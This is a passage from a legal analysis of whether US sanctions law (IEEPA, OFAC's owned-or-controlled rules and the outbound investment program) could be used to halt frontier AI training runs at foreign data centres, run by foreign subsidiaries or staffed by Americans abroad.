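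Three people who made TikTok videos won a second case, *Marland v. Trump*, on October 30, 2020, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. From November 12, the remaining prohibitions would have cut off services the app needed. *An "IEEPA-Free Zone" for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?*, an article from the American Society of International Law, explains that the court looked at the practical effect, which was that Americans could no longer have used the app to exchange informational materials. The court said the government's narrower reading ignored Congress's deliberate choice of the word "indirectly".

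Nichols blocked the remaining prohibitions on December 7, this time based on the government's aims. It wanted to stop data from reaching China and propaganda from reaching the United States, and both were information. According to Hogan Lovells' *Court rulings reinforce limitations on sweeping executive orders based on IEEPA*, he also rejected an exception for cyber-espionage. The government appealed, arguing that he had misunderstood the ban's purpose, but President Biden revoked the TikTok order in June 2021 before an appeals court ruled.

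### Does the exemption protect training?

These rulings help a developer less than they appear to, because the exemption protects imports and exports, and a computation that starts and finishes on chips in Norway is neither. TikTok's users were using the app to send each other videos that already existed or that they made themselves, whereas a cluster in Narvik is mainly used for computing.

The Treasury's sanctions rules make a similar distinction. The rules for Iran, for example, limit the exemption to materials that were "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, and exclude exports of software subject to Commerce's export controls. On that reading, the president could not use IEEPA to stop someone from emailing a finished model that is not export-controlled, but he could stop work on an unfinished one. A court might disagree, because the words "fully created" do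 not appear in the statute.

The outcome could also depend on how the president justified the order. If he said he wanted to prevent a model from taking dangerous actions, the order's purpose would not be to control information. If he said the model would spread dangerous knowledge, his argument would be much more like the government's in the TikTok case. Under the *Marland* court's approach, the developer could also argue that a halt, whatever its purpose, had the practical effect of preventing any exchange of the model.

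An order that let training continue but barred the company from bringing the checkpoint into the United States would be the most vulnerable to legal challenge, because it would directly restrict the import of an existing file. The government could not rely on a general exception for dangerous information, since Nichols refused to create one for espionage.

The statute has a narrower exception for exports that the government controls under certain other laws, including parts of the Export Administration Act of 1979. Commerce briefly controlled exports of some advanced model weights under a January 2025 rule that the Trump administration abandoned that May. A new control of this kind could remove the exemption for weights leaving the United States, though a developer might object that Congress largely replaced the 1979 act in 2018 without updating IEEPA's reference to it. The exception covers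 only exports, so it would not help the government stop a checkpoint from entering the country.

The government has not taken a clear position since. In a challenge to sanctions on the International Criminal Court, the ACLU (2025) complained that government lawyers had acknowledged the exemption but had not clearly conceded that it protected the plaintiffs' work. A developer could expect a similar dispute over training.

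### What the tariff decision means for a halt order

In *Learning Resources*, its most important recent reading of IEEPA, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the law does not authorize tariffs. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs, relying on IEEPA's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property.

The majority reasoned that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that IEEPA mentions neither tariffs nor duties. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. No earlier president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs.

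None of that reasoning directly undermines an order to halt training, which would raise no revenue and would rely on a verb in the statute, "prohibit." The majority described "prohibiting transactions" as an ordinary use of IEEPA and cited an order that banned dealings with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. Justice Kavanaugh objected in dissent that the decision let the president block all imports from China but not charge a $1 tariff on them. If he was right, a complete ban can be easier to justify under IEEPA than a milder measure.

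The decision makes it harder to stretch IEEPA beyond the powers it lists. The majority said that IEEPA lacks the sweeping language of a trade law that lets the president take whatever action he considers necessary to adjust imports. The Defense Production Act's allocation power comes closer to that language but does not contain the word "prohibit". Justice Jackson quoted a 1977 Senate report that described IEEPA's purpose as controlling or freezing "property transactions where a foreign interest is involved". A developer could argue from this that training is an activity, not a property transaction, although the government could point to the word "use" in IEEPA's text.

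### The split over major questions

The justices disagreed about whether the major questions doctrine applied. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, applied it and found no clear authorization for tariffs. They refused to exempt emergency statutes from the doctrine, or to exempt tariffs because tariffs affect foreign relations. Roberts left open how the doctrine applies to other powers in foreign affairs.

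Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, reached the same result through ordinary interpretation. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, would not use the doctrine in foreign affairs cases, and thought Congress had clearly authorized tariffs anyway. He counted six justices who would not apply the doctrine in such cases and called whether it applies there "at least an open" question.

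That count is encouraging for a president, but it does not guarantee six votes for a halt order. Kagan relies partly on "common sense" about what Congress normally delegates, and her group could conclude that Congress did not intend IEEPA to control American companies' research. Kavanaugh's group would first have to accept that a case about an American developer was a foreign affairs case, which they might do more readily for chips in Abu Dhabi than for chips in Texas.

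Gorsuch would ask whether the president had constitutional power of his own over the subject. He thought the doctrine might apply with less force where the powers of Congress and the president overlap, as they do over the armed forces. It might therefore apply with less force to a halt order that protected American forces from an imminent attack, but probably not to one that regulated a company's commercial work abroad, since the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce.

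If the doctrine did apply, the developer could point out that no president has used IEEPA to stop an American company from creating a product because the product itself was dangerous. The government would answer that presidents have banned Americans' dealings with foreign property for decades, and that Congress wrote "prohibit" and "use" into the statute. That answer is convincing if the order forbids American companies to rent foreign-owned chips for large training runs because of a specific risk at the foreign sites. It is much weaker if the president considers the model equally dangerous everywhere and relies on a Norwegian electricity contract to bring the training run under IEEPA.

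## When do sanctions rules bind a foreign company that Americans own?

Most sanctions programs under IEEPA bind an American company and its foreign branches but not its foreign subsidiaries. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that writes and enforces sanctions rules, usually applies its prohibitions to "US persons". A typical definition, in eCFR's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012), excludes a company incorporated in Norway even if a Delaware company owns all its shares, as does the definition in Commerce's proposed reporting rule for AI training.

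A halt order written in these terms would therefore stop a training run at a branch in Narvik but not one at a subsidiary next door. The parent could not help with the subsidiary's run, because sanctions rules normally also forbid US persons to facilitate what they may not do themselves. But a subsidiary with its own chips, staff and checkpoint could continue the run without the parent's help.

To close that gap, the Treasury has sometimes used an owned-or-controlled rule, which applies a US prohibition to foreign companies that US persons own or control. It has done so for Cuba, for Iran during the hostage crisis, and again for Iran since 2012.

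### Cuba and the hostage crisis

The Cuba sanctions rules treat a US-owned foreign company as if it were American. They apply to every "person subject to US jurisdiction", which eCFR's *Person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States* (1985) defines to include any organization, "wherever organized or doing business", that US citizens, residents or organizations own or control. The definition doesn't set a minimum ownership percentage or a test for control.

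A president could not simply copy these rules for AI, because they rest on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which eCFR's *Cuban Assets Control Regulations* lists as an authority. In 1977, Congress limited that act's emergency powers to wartime and created IEEPA for other emergencies, but it let existing programs such as the Cuban embargo continue. The Cuba rules still matter for IEEPA because both statutes cover persons and property "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". The Treasury had already been applying that phrase to American-owned foreign companies for years when Congress reused it in 1977.

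The Treasury soon read IEEPA the same way. President Carter first used the law on November 14, 1979, to freeze Iranian government property, ten days after the American embassy in Tehran was seized. The hostage-crisis rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces with IEEPA listed among their authorities, also cover foreign organizations that Americans own or control. Their definition is slightly wider than the Cuban one because it includes ownership by anyone physically in the United States.

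This is the best evidence that the executive branch has thought from the beginning that IEEPA can bind foreign subsidiaries, but it is not a judicial precedent. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld Carter's settlement of the Iran hostage crisis, including the transfer of frozen assets, without deciding whether the freeze could bind a foreign company because Americans owned it.

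### The current Iran rule

President Clinton banned most trade with Iran in 1995 but left out American companies' foreign subsidiaries. Halliburton, an American oil services company, worked in Iran through a subsidiary registered in the Cayman Islands until 2007. In February 2012, the basic prohibitions still covered US persons and their foreign branches but not every company they owned or controlled, according to TURBOFAC's *OFAC IRAN IFSR 31 CFR 561.202* (2012).

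Congress changed this in August 2012 with section 218 of the Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act. That section gave the president 60 days to prohibit foreign entities that a US person owns or controls from knowingly dealing with Iran in ways that would be illegal for a US person. OFAC's rule implementing the ban, section 560.215, is still in force.

Under the rule, a US person owns or controls a foreign entity if any one of three things is true:

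- The US person holds at least 50 percent of the equity, by vote or by value.
- The US person holds a majority of the seats on the board.
- The US person otherwise controls the entity's actions, policies or personnel decisions.

The statute's ownership test requires more than 50 percent, while OFAC's also covers exactly 50 percent. A joint venture that an American and a Norwegian company own equally, with equal seats on the board, therefore meets OFAC's ownership test but not the statute's. Unless the American partner controls the venture in some other way, OFAC's rule can apply to it only under IEEPA itself, which OFAC evidently thought gave it enough authority.

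The control test can cover a company in which Americans hold only a minority stake. For example, an American firm with 30 percent of a venture might control it by hiring its managers and running its daily operations under a contract. The tests would probably not cover a foreign company whose shares are spread among many unrelated American funds, because the tests depend on what a single US person holds.

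### Why the parent pays

The prohibition in section 560.215 applies to the subsidiary, but the civil penalty for a violation falls on the American parent. According to a law firm's commentary on Mondaq (2012), the parent appears to be strictly liable, so it can owe the penalty even if no American took part and the parent didn't know about the violation. The subsidiary must have acted knowingly, though having reason to know is enough.

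Penalizing the American parent is practical because it has money in the United States and an American court can order it to pay. A Norwegian subsidiary may have no assets in the United States, and Norway would be unlikely to help collect a fine for conduct that Norwegian law permits. The parent can also instruct the subsidiary's directors or replace them, and the threat of a penalty gives it a reason to do so.

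The maximum civil penalty under IEEPA is the greater of twice the transaction's value and a fixed sum, which was originally $250,000 and has since been raised for inflation. If a subsidiary rented a cluster for $400 million for a forbidden training run, its parent could owe up to $800 million. The calculation would be harder if the subsidiary used its own chips, because there might be no transaction with an obvious price. Section 218 extends only the civil penalties to the parent. Criminal liability under IEEPA still requires a person to willfully commit, conspire in or assist a violation.

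The 2012 statute let a parent avoid the penalty by selling the subsidiary or ending its business with it within 180 days of enactment. That suited Congress's aim of separating American companies from Iran, but it would work badly for AI. If a parent sold a data center during a training run, the run would continue under a new owner whom American officials had less power to influence.

### Did the president need a new statute?

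A developer would argue that section 218 shows the limits of IEEPA, because Congress would have had no reason to pass a law about foreign subsidiaries if the president could already bind them. In 2019, Congress similarly required rules barring foreign companies that American financial institutions own or control from dealings with North Korea.

The government's answer rests on the wording of section 218, which provides that the president "shall prohibit" the dealings. Congress uses that wording when it wants an official to use a power he already has but has been neglecting. Clinton's decision to leave subsidiaries out in 1995 does not prove that he lacked the power to include them. European governments had long objected to American rules for companies in Europe, and avoiding that dispute was reason enough to leave subsidiaries out.

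The second part of section 218 supports the developer more than the first. The first part prohibits the subsidiary's conduct, and may only have required what IEEPA already allowed. The second penalizes the parent for the subsidiary's violation. IEEPA's own penalty provision covers people who violate an order, attempt or conspire to do so, or cause a violation. A parent that knew nothing has done none of these, so Congress probably did have to change the law to penalize it.

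A president relying on IEEPA alone would therefore have a weak legal basis for making a parent company automatically liable for its subsidiary's training run. He would do better to require the parent itself to act, for example by stopping the subsidiary, and to penalize it if it failed to do so.

### Is a Norwegian subsidiary subject to US jurisdiction?

A rule that binds the subsidiary directly has to fit IEEPA's phrase "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". The presumption against extraterritoriality does not settle what that phrase means. Even if a court agrees that IEEPA applies abroad, *RJR Nabisco* requires the court to respect the limits Congress set, and this phrase is one of them. The phrase is also circular, because it gives the president power over people subject to US jurisdiction without identifying who they are.

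The government would rely mainly on the phrase's history. The Treasury had read it to include foreign subsidiaries before 1977, and Congress kept it. The law that created IEEPA also amended the Export Administration Act to cover exports by "any person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", so that officials could control goods that American companies' subsidiaries made and sold abroad. It would be odd if the phrase included subsidiaries in one part of that law and excluded them in another.

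The developer would start with the ordinary rule that a company is legally separate from its shareholders. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to hold a parent liable for its subsidiary's polluting factory merely because it owned and controlled the subsidiary. The parent could be liable if it had itself operated the factory, or if the subsidiary was a sham. The developer could add that IEEPA can apply abroad without binding subsidiaries, because it would still cover American citizens and foreign branches of American companies. It could also point out that when Congress wanted to cover subsidiaries in 2012 and 2019, it used the words "owned or controlled".

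The best-known recent prosecutions of foreigners under IEEPA do not resolve this question. Reza Zarrab, a gold trader with Turkish and Iranian citizenship, was in Turkey when, according to prosecutors, he hid Iranian customers behind front companies so that American banks would process their dollar payments. After his arrest in Miami in 2016, he argued that IEEPA did not cover what a foreigner did abroad. Judge Richard Berman in New York refused to dismiss the charge because the scheme allegedly caused banks in the United States to export services to Iran. In 2020, Berman rejected a similar argument from Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank accused of joining the scheme. When the Supreme Court considered Halkbank's case in 2023, it addressed the immunity of state-owned companies, not how far IEEPA extends.

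In both cases the link to the United States was the banks' work there, not who owned the defendant. The government could use the same reasoning against a Norwegian subsidiary that tricked engineers in California into supervising a forbidden run, but not against one that trained a model with its own staff on its own chips, because nobody in the United States would have done anything.

In a related appeal in 2020, the federal appeals court in New York set another limit, holding that avoiding sanctions the government has only threatened is not itself a crime under IEEPA. Mehmet Hakan Atilla, a Halkbank manager, had been convicted partly on the theory that he helped others avoid sanctions that Washington was threatening to impose on foreign banks. The court still upheld his conviction because of the services exported from American banks. A president could similarly threaten to cut a foreign data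 center company off from the dollar if it continued a training run. The threat might work very well, but the company would break no US law by ignoring it.

A halt rule would also require a broader reading of the disputed phrase than the Iran rules do. Those rules forbid a subsidiary from dealing with a hostile government or people under its control. A halt rule for Narvik would forbid a Norwegian company from using its own machines in Norway, possibly with no foreign adversary involved. The argument for binding the subsidiary directly is reasonable, but a court could easily reject it. The argument for ordering the Delaware parent to act is much stronger, because the parent is plainly subject to US jurisdiction.

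### When the subsidiary disobeys

OFAC's settlements under the Iran rule show that a parent's instructions may achieve little. In May 2013, Stanley Black & Decker, an American toolmaker, bought 60 percent of Jiangsu Guoqiang Tools, a Chinese company that had been selling to Iran. Guoqiang agreed to stop as a condition of the deal, and Stanley trained Guoqiang's staff in the sanctions rules but did not check whether the sales had ended. Within weeks, Guoqiang was again sending tools and parts to Iran, through trading companies in the United Arab Emirates and China and with false shipping documents. It made or attempted 23 shipments, worth about $3.2 million. Stanley reported the matter, and in 2019 the two companies agreed to pay $1,869,144.

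Kollmorgen, an American maker of motion-control equipment, took more precautions and still had to pay. It bought a Turkish company, Elsim, in 2013, told it to stop serving Iranian customers, trained its employees and set up an ethics hotline. Elsim's managers kept sending technicians to Iran, told them to record the trips as vacation, and threatened to fire those who refused to go. OFAC praised Kollmorgen's compliance efforts and settled six apparent violations for $13,381. It also imposed sanctions on the Elsim manager it held responsible.

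The outcome of a smaller case depended on what the parent had told its subsidiary. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Sanctions Violations Yield Penalty for U.S. Company* describes an American company whose subsidiary exported weighing equipment from Italy to Iran through a distributor in the UAE. The parent's import-export coordinator had warned the subsidiary's general manager that such sales were illegal, but had not explained further or provided a translation. The company paid $60,764 for eight apparent violations.

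In the Stanley and Kollmorgen cases, OFAC settled in 2019 over conduct that had begun in 2013. A penalty that arrives years later can discourage the next violation, but a training run is over in months, so the government would need the parent to act before the run finished. An AI company may find this easier than a toolmaker would, because it can often see the subsidiary's jobs over the network and revoke its staff's access. But local managers who controlled the machines could disconnect them from headquarters, and they could falsely report that the run had stopped, much as Elsim falsified vacation records.

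### A sanctions rule with compute thresholds

The closest existing model for an AI rule is the Treasury's outbound investment rule, which restricts American investment in certain Chinese technology companies. President Biden ordered it in August 2023 under an IEEPA emergency. The Treasury published the final version as *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), and it took effect on January 2, 2025. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Treasury does not review each deal, unlike the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States. Investors have to work out for themselves which deals are forbidden.

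For AI, the answer can depend on how much computation the Chinese company uses to train a model. The *Outbound Investment Security Rule (U.S. Treasury)* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, generally bars Americans from investing in a company that develops a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological sequences. Above 10^23 operations, the investor has to notify the Treasury. Separate tests apply to models for military, surveillance and some other uses, whatever their size. A halt order at 10^27 operations would use a measure that US rules already use, at 100 times the main threshold for a banned investment.

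The rule binds US persons. A US parent must "take all reasonable steps to prohibit and prevent" any deal by a foreign entity it controls if the parent could not lawfully make that deal itself. To judge whether the steps were reasonable, the Treasury considers whether the parent signed compliance agreements with the subsidiary, used its shareholder rights, trained the staff, kept internal controls and audited them.

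This standard is more lenient than the Iran rule's. Stanley, which did not check what Guoqiang was doing, would probably have failed it, but Kollmorgen might have owed nothing. The difference could matter for a halt order, because a parent might do everything in its power and the host country's law could still prevent the subsidiary from complying.

The outbound rule also defines control more narrowly. A US person controls a foreign entity if it holds more than 50 percent of the voting interest or of the board's voting power, or if it is the general partner, managing member or investment adviser. The rule has no general test for control by other means, and it doesn't cover a venture owned exactly half and half. In a chain of companies, the Treasury attributes all of a company's holdings to its majority owner, but only a proportional share to a smaller owner. If an American company owns 60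 percent of a Dutch firm that owns 51 percent of a Norwegian one, it controls both. If it owns only 40 percent of the Dutch firm, the Treasury attributes 20.4 percent of the Norwegian firm to it.

Under a separate provision for individuals, a US person may not "knowingly direct" a forbidden deal by a foreign company. This applies to officers, directors and others with executive responsibilities who use their authority to order or approve the deal. They can avoid liability by recusing themselves. An American executive at a foreign joint venture can therefore be bound even if no American controls the venture.

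The rule's structure suits an order to halt training better than its subject does. It controls where Americans invest, because their money and expertise could help a rival. It doesn't order anyone to stop training, not even the Chinese developer whose model crosses the threshold. The duty to restrain controlled foreign entities also rested on IEEPA alone for almost a year, and no court ruled in that time on whether IEEPA was enough.

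### From sanctions rule to statute

In December 2025, Congress gave the outbound investment program its own statutory basis in the Defense Production Act. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025) adds a Title VIII that lets the Treasury secretary prohibit certain investments in technologies including AI systems and high-performance computing. Penalties match those under IEEPA, and the secretary can also compel a company to undo a forbidden investment.

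Section 801(a) of the new law uses the phrase "controlled foreign entity", but Congress did not define it, so the Treasury has to decide how much ownership or control is enough. *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, nonetheless describes the law as having no concept of a controlled foreign entity.

Either side could cite the new law, as with section 218. A developer would argue that Congress again had to name controlled foreign entities before anyone could be sure that a rule covered them. The government would reply that Congress kept a program that presidents had built on IEEPA, and expressly preserved the president's IEEPA powers in section 806. That reply is reasonable, but section 806 only leaves those powers as they were, without confirming that they extend to foreign subsidiaries.

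Title VIII covers investments connected to six "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro), so it would not itself support a halt order at Narvik, Sines or Abu Dhabi. It could affect a site elsewhere if the other party came from one of those six countries. For example, the secretary could bar an American company from forming a joint venture in the UAE with a Chinese partner to develop AI. The secretary can add new kinds of transactions after public comment, but only those that contribute to the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern. An American company training its own model in Norway would not be covered unless officials could connect the training to one of those countries.

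According to Counsel Stack's *Prohibition on investments* (2025), the new title expires in December 2032, seven years after enactment. The rest of the act has a different expiry date, so the title should survive even if Congress lets the allocation power end this month.

U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), proposed on October 22 and open for comment until December 7, would replace the Treasury's current rule and drop the compute thresholds for banned investments. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains that Americans could not invest in a covered Chinese developer of any AI system, which the proposal calls a "super intelligence system". This would simplify the investment rule, since officials would no longer have to find out how a Chinese company trained its model. A halt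 order would still need a threshold, because without one it would stop every small research project at a site.

### How a halt rule might read

A president could combine the Iran rule's prohibition with the outbound rule's duty on the parent. After declaring an emergency over a threat from certain foreign computing sites, he could let the commerce secretary issue a rule whose core read like this:

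> No entity outside the United States that a US person owns or controls may knowingly use computing capacity at a listed site to train an AI model with more than 10^27 operations in total. A US person that owns or controls such an entity must take all reasonable steps to prevent that use.

If a court decided that the first sentence exceeded IEEPA because the subsidiary was not subject to US jurisdiction, the second sentence might survive. IEEPA lets the president "direct" and "compel" as well as prohibit, and it covers the exercise of rights over foreign property. The government could defend the second sentence by arguing that a parent exercises such rights when it decides how its subsidiary uses its chips.

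The drafters would have to apply the limit to a run's total operations across every site and checkpoint. Otherwise, a company could pause just below the limit and continue elsewhere as if starting a new run. They would also have to forbid the parent from selling the subsidiary, its chips or the checkpoint to a buyer who intended to finish the run. They could offer licenses for runs that met security conditions, as OFAC does for some dealings its Iran rule otherwise forbids.

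The rule would be unnecessary in case 1, because an ordinary prohibition on US persons already covers a foreign branch, as long as the government can identify a foreign interest in the property.

The rule is meant for cases like Case 2, where the subsidiary is wholly owned and so meets every version of the ownership test. The parent would have to order the subsidiary's directors to stop the run, replace them if they refused, and cut off any software or remote access the run depended on. If it did all this and the local technicians still kept the machines going, the parent would owe a penalty under the Iran rule's approach, but perhaps not under a duty to take reasonable steps.

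The result in case 3 would depend on which definition of control the drafters chose. The American company has 30 percent of the shares and a minority of the board seats, so it would not control the joint venture under the outbound rule's test. Under the Iran rule's broader test, it might control the venture if it ran the cluster under a management contract, but a veto over the annual budget would probably not be enough.

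In case 4, the rule would still not cover the foreign landlord, and the American tenant would already be covered as a US person. But the tenant might sign the lease through an Irish subsidiary and have its engineers launch the jobs from Dublin. A prohibition addressed only to US persons would then cover neither the subsidiary nor the landlord. An owned-or-controlled rule would cover the subsidiary, and its parent in California would have to make it stop.

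## What may American staff at a foreign site not do?

Even if a court decides that IEEPA does not bind a foreign subsidiary directly, the president can still give orders to the Americans who work for it. Congress can command citizens abroad, as it did with Harry Blackmer in Paris, and most IEEPA sanctions already apply to Americans wherever they are. A halt order limited to US persons would deprive the subsidiary of American managers, engineers and suppliers, but the training run would stop only if the remaining staff could not continue it without them.

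### Who counts as a US person abroad?

The Iran sanctions rules in the eCFR, like Commerce's proposed reporting rule, cover US citizens, permanent residents, and anyone physically in the United States. Citizens are covered even if they hold a second passport or have always lived abroad. A Norwegian engineer who works in Narvik is a US person only while she is in the United States, such as during a trip to San Francisco for a meeting.

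The employer's nationality doesn't matter either. An American who works for an Emirati company under an Emirati contract has the same duties as one who works for a Delaware company.

### Approving, financing and referring

Sanctions rules usually start by forbidding US persons to provide services. Under a halt rule written this way, an American in Abu Dhabi could not write code for a forbidden training run, adjust its settings or repair the chips used for it.

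A ban on facilitation goes further. Under section 560.208 of the Iran rules, no US person may "approve, finance, facilitate, or guarantee" a foreign person's transaction if a US person could not lawfully carry it out, even if the foreign person is doing nothing illegal. If an Emirati subsidiary lawfully continued a training run, an American finance director who approved its electricity budget could still break US law.

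Section 560.417 gives less obvious examples. An American company may not change its own procedures, or a foreign affiliate's, so that the affiliate can take on a forbidden job without the American approval it used to need. The company also may not change an affiliate's policies specifically to facilitate such business, or send a foreigner business that it has to turn down itself. Under a similar rule halting AI training, a headquarters in California could not start letting its Abu Dhabi office approve large training runs on its own, or pass a customer's request for one to a firm in London. *OFAC IRAN ITSR 31 CFR 560.417*, a commentary on the section, notes that the section's wording suggests a policy change can be a violation even if no transaction follows.

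The Treasury's former rules for Sudan exempted purely clerical or reporting work. An American could report on the results of a subsidiary's trade with Sudan, but could not finance or insure it. The Iran provisions on facilitation contain no such exemption. A halt rule would need one, because otherwise an accountant in Ohio who recorded the site's power bills might not know whether her work was legal.

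The president would have to write the facilitation ban into the order, because IEEPA does not contain a general one. According to *OFAC Note Implicit "Facilitation" Prohibitions*, every IEEPA embargo active in April 2024 explicitly banned facilitation, but the bans for North Korea and Syria appeared to cover only certain types of transactions.

### Stepping aside

Companies often deal with these bans through recusal, in which American managers and engineers withdraw from a matter and leave it to foreign colleagues. The outbound investment rule expressly exempts American executives who recuse themselves from liability for directing a forbidden deal. The Iran rules do not mention recusal, but an American who takes no part in a transaction has not approved or facilitated it.

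If a site's procedures have always allowed an Emirati deputy to approve training jobs, the American director can stay out of the decision. But if the jobs needed the director's signature until the halt rule took effect, removing that requirement would itself be facilitation under a rule worded like section 560.417.

American companies ran into this problem after the 2015 nuclear deal, when the US government wanted to let their foreign subsidiaries trade with Iran. In January 2016, the Treasury issued General License H, which allowed the parent companies to change their policies for that purpose and to keep sharing automated email, accounting and other computer systems with the subsidiaries. The Treasury revoked the license in 2018, after the United States left the deal.

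Shared systems would be an even bigger problem for an AI company. A subsidiary's cluster may depend on the parent's code library, scheduling software and login system, which would keep supporting the training run even after every American manager had withdrawn from it. The parent might have to end the subsidiary's access to these systems or apply for a license.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security addressed recusal under its own export rules in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). It said that Americans at a multinational company might comply by "simply excluding themselves" from restricted activities. But it warned that a company may violate the rules if, to avoid needing a license, it withholds information that its American executives would normally receive. The bureau was more lenient than the Treasury about referrals, allowing clerical staff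 to pass a matter to a foreign colleague if they are only carrying out someone else's decision.

Recusal can also defeat the purpose of a halt order. An American director who steps aside obeys the ban, but the run continues, and the director may have been the person best placed to end it. A duty on the parent to take all reasonable steps to stop its subsidiary would conflict with recusal, because the parent would need its managers to stay involved. The drafters could resolve this conflict by requiring Americans to cancel the job and revoke access to it before they withdraw, and by exempting from the ban anything they do to shut the run down.

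### An example from the Gulf

Suppose a subsidiary incorporated in Abu Dhabi is halfway through a training run that will exceed 10^27 operations. A halt rule forbids US persons to use the site for such a run or to facilitate one. A court has suspended the parts of the rule that bind the subsidiary and require its parent to restrain it.

Because the site director is American, he has to stop approving the run's budget, assigning technicians to it and signing contracts for it. He can still manage the rest of the site, including the machines that answer queries from local hospitals. He can't ask his Emirati deputy to take over the run, though the deputy may take it over if existing procedures allow it.

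One of the engineers has Lebanese and American citizenship and has lived in Beirut most of her life. She has to stop repairing the run's chips and adjusting its settings, just as an engineer from Ohio would. Her employer is an Emirati company that may lawfully continue the run, so it might dismiss her for refusing to work, and the US rule would not protect her job.

Another engineer is an Indian citizen living in Abu Dhabi, and the rule lets him continue. He would have to stop if he traveled to California. He also can't trick Americans into helping, for instance by disguising a fault in the training run as a problem with the hospital service. That would cause a violation, much as prosecutors said Reza Zarrab did by deceiving American banks.

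The team in California holds the credentials that control the training run. Everyone on the team has to stop working on the run, including a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa, because the rule covers anyone in the United States. They can't fix bugs, restart the run after a failure, or send passwords or encryption keys to their colleague in Abu Dhabi.

But the job may keep running for days without human help, because software can restart it after routine chip failures. The company could argue that its engineers were no longer using the site. The government would answer that they had left their own program running on it. The order should prevent this dispute by requiring the team to cancel the job.

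Once the team has canceled the training run, the Indian engineer may be able to restart it. He has physical access to the machines, but he also needs the training code and a readable checkpoint. If the checkpoints are encrypted and only the California team has the keys, he has nothing to resume from. If he has the code and an unencrypted copy, he and a few foreign colleagues could probably continue. But if the model stopped improving, they might struggle to find out why without the people who designed it. The company decides who holds the keys long before any halt order, and that decision may matter more than the citizenship of the staff at the site.

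### Fines and prison

Section 206 of IEEPA (50 U.S.C. 1705) sets the same maximum civil penalty for an individual as for a parent company. The maximum is the greater of a fixed sum and twice the value of the transaction. The United States Code's *Penalties* (2023) gives the fixed sum as $250,000, but inflation adjustments have raised it to $377,700 per violation.

That amount dates from January 2025 and still applies in December 2026. *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, from the White House budget office (OMB), explains that a government shutdown had left the office without the October 2025 price data it needed to calculate a new amount. The law firm Baker McKenzie confirms that the cancellation covers OFAC's penalties.

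OFAC can impose a civil penalty without proving that the person knew about the rule or meant to break it. If the American director approved a $30 million electricity contract for the run, he could owe up to $60 million. An engineer's work may have no obvious price, so the fixed sum would probably apply. If officials treated ten restarts of a job as ten violations, the maximum would be almost $3.8 million. OFAC usually settles for much less than the maximum and would normally consider how much the person knew.

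Violating IEEPA is a crime only if the violation is willful, which courts generally take to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. PolicyRisk's *Penalties* gives a ten-year deadline for enforcement, so an engineer could face a case long after the model was finished. Prosecutors could prove willfulness much more easily if officials had sent the engineer a copy of the order.

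### A conference talk and a chess match

Virgil Griffith, a US citizen who worked for the Ethereum Foundation, a cryptocurrency organization, went to prison for advising North Korea. He spoke at a 2019 cryptocurrency conference in Pyongyang after the US government had refused him permission to go (Associated Press, *US cryptocurrency expert Virgil Griffith jailed 63 months*). His family and people at his company had also tried to dissuade him (Van Voris, 2022). Federal prosecutors describe his offense as conspiring to provide services, including technical advice on using cryptocurrency to evade sanctions (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *United States Citizen Who Conspired To Assist North Korea In Evading Sanctions*).

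Griffith pleaded guilty in September 2021 to conspiring to violate IEEPA. In April 2022, Judge P. Kevin Castel sentenced him to 63 months in prison and fined him $100,000. Castel said Griffith had known his actions were illegal and had hoped to become "a crypto hero", according to Blockworks' *Virgil Griffith Sentenced to 5 Years in Prison*. A court later cut the sentence by seven months under new sentencing guidelines (NK News' *US crypto guru who helped North Korea evade sanctions gets reduced sentence*).

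Like Griffith, an engineer who advised a foreign team on a forbidden training run would be providing a technical service without shipping any goods. But Griffith was helping a hostile government evade sanctions, and a jury might feel differently about an engineer who kept working for her usual employer in a friendly country. Because Griffith pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether IEEPA's exemption for information protected any of his talk.

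A citizen can escape punishment by staying away from the United States, as the chess champion Bobby Fischer did. In 1992, the Treasury warned him that playing a match in Yugoslavia would violate sanctions under IEEPA. He played anyway and won about $3.35 million. A grand jury indicted him that December, but he never returned to the United States. Japan detained him in 2004 over his passport and released him after Iceland gave him citizenship. He died in Iceland in 2008 without standing trial.

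Few engineers would want to live as fugitives abroad. An engineer with a house or parents in California has strong reasons to obey US law even if the host country would never extradite her.

### When Americans left Chinese chip plants

In October 2022, the Commerce Department tested such a threat on a whole industry. A new export rule required US persons to get a license before helping to supply or service Chinese plants that made advanced chips, even if the equipment had no American content. *Prohibited US Person Activities* (Georgi, Hassoun and colleagues, 2022) describes the ban on shipping such items when the US person knows that a covered plant will use them. The rule also covered facilitating the shipments and servicing the equipment.

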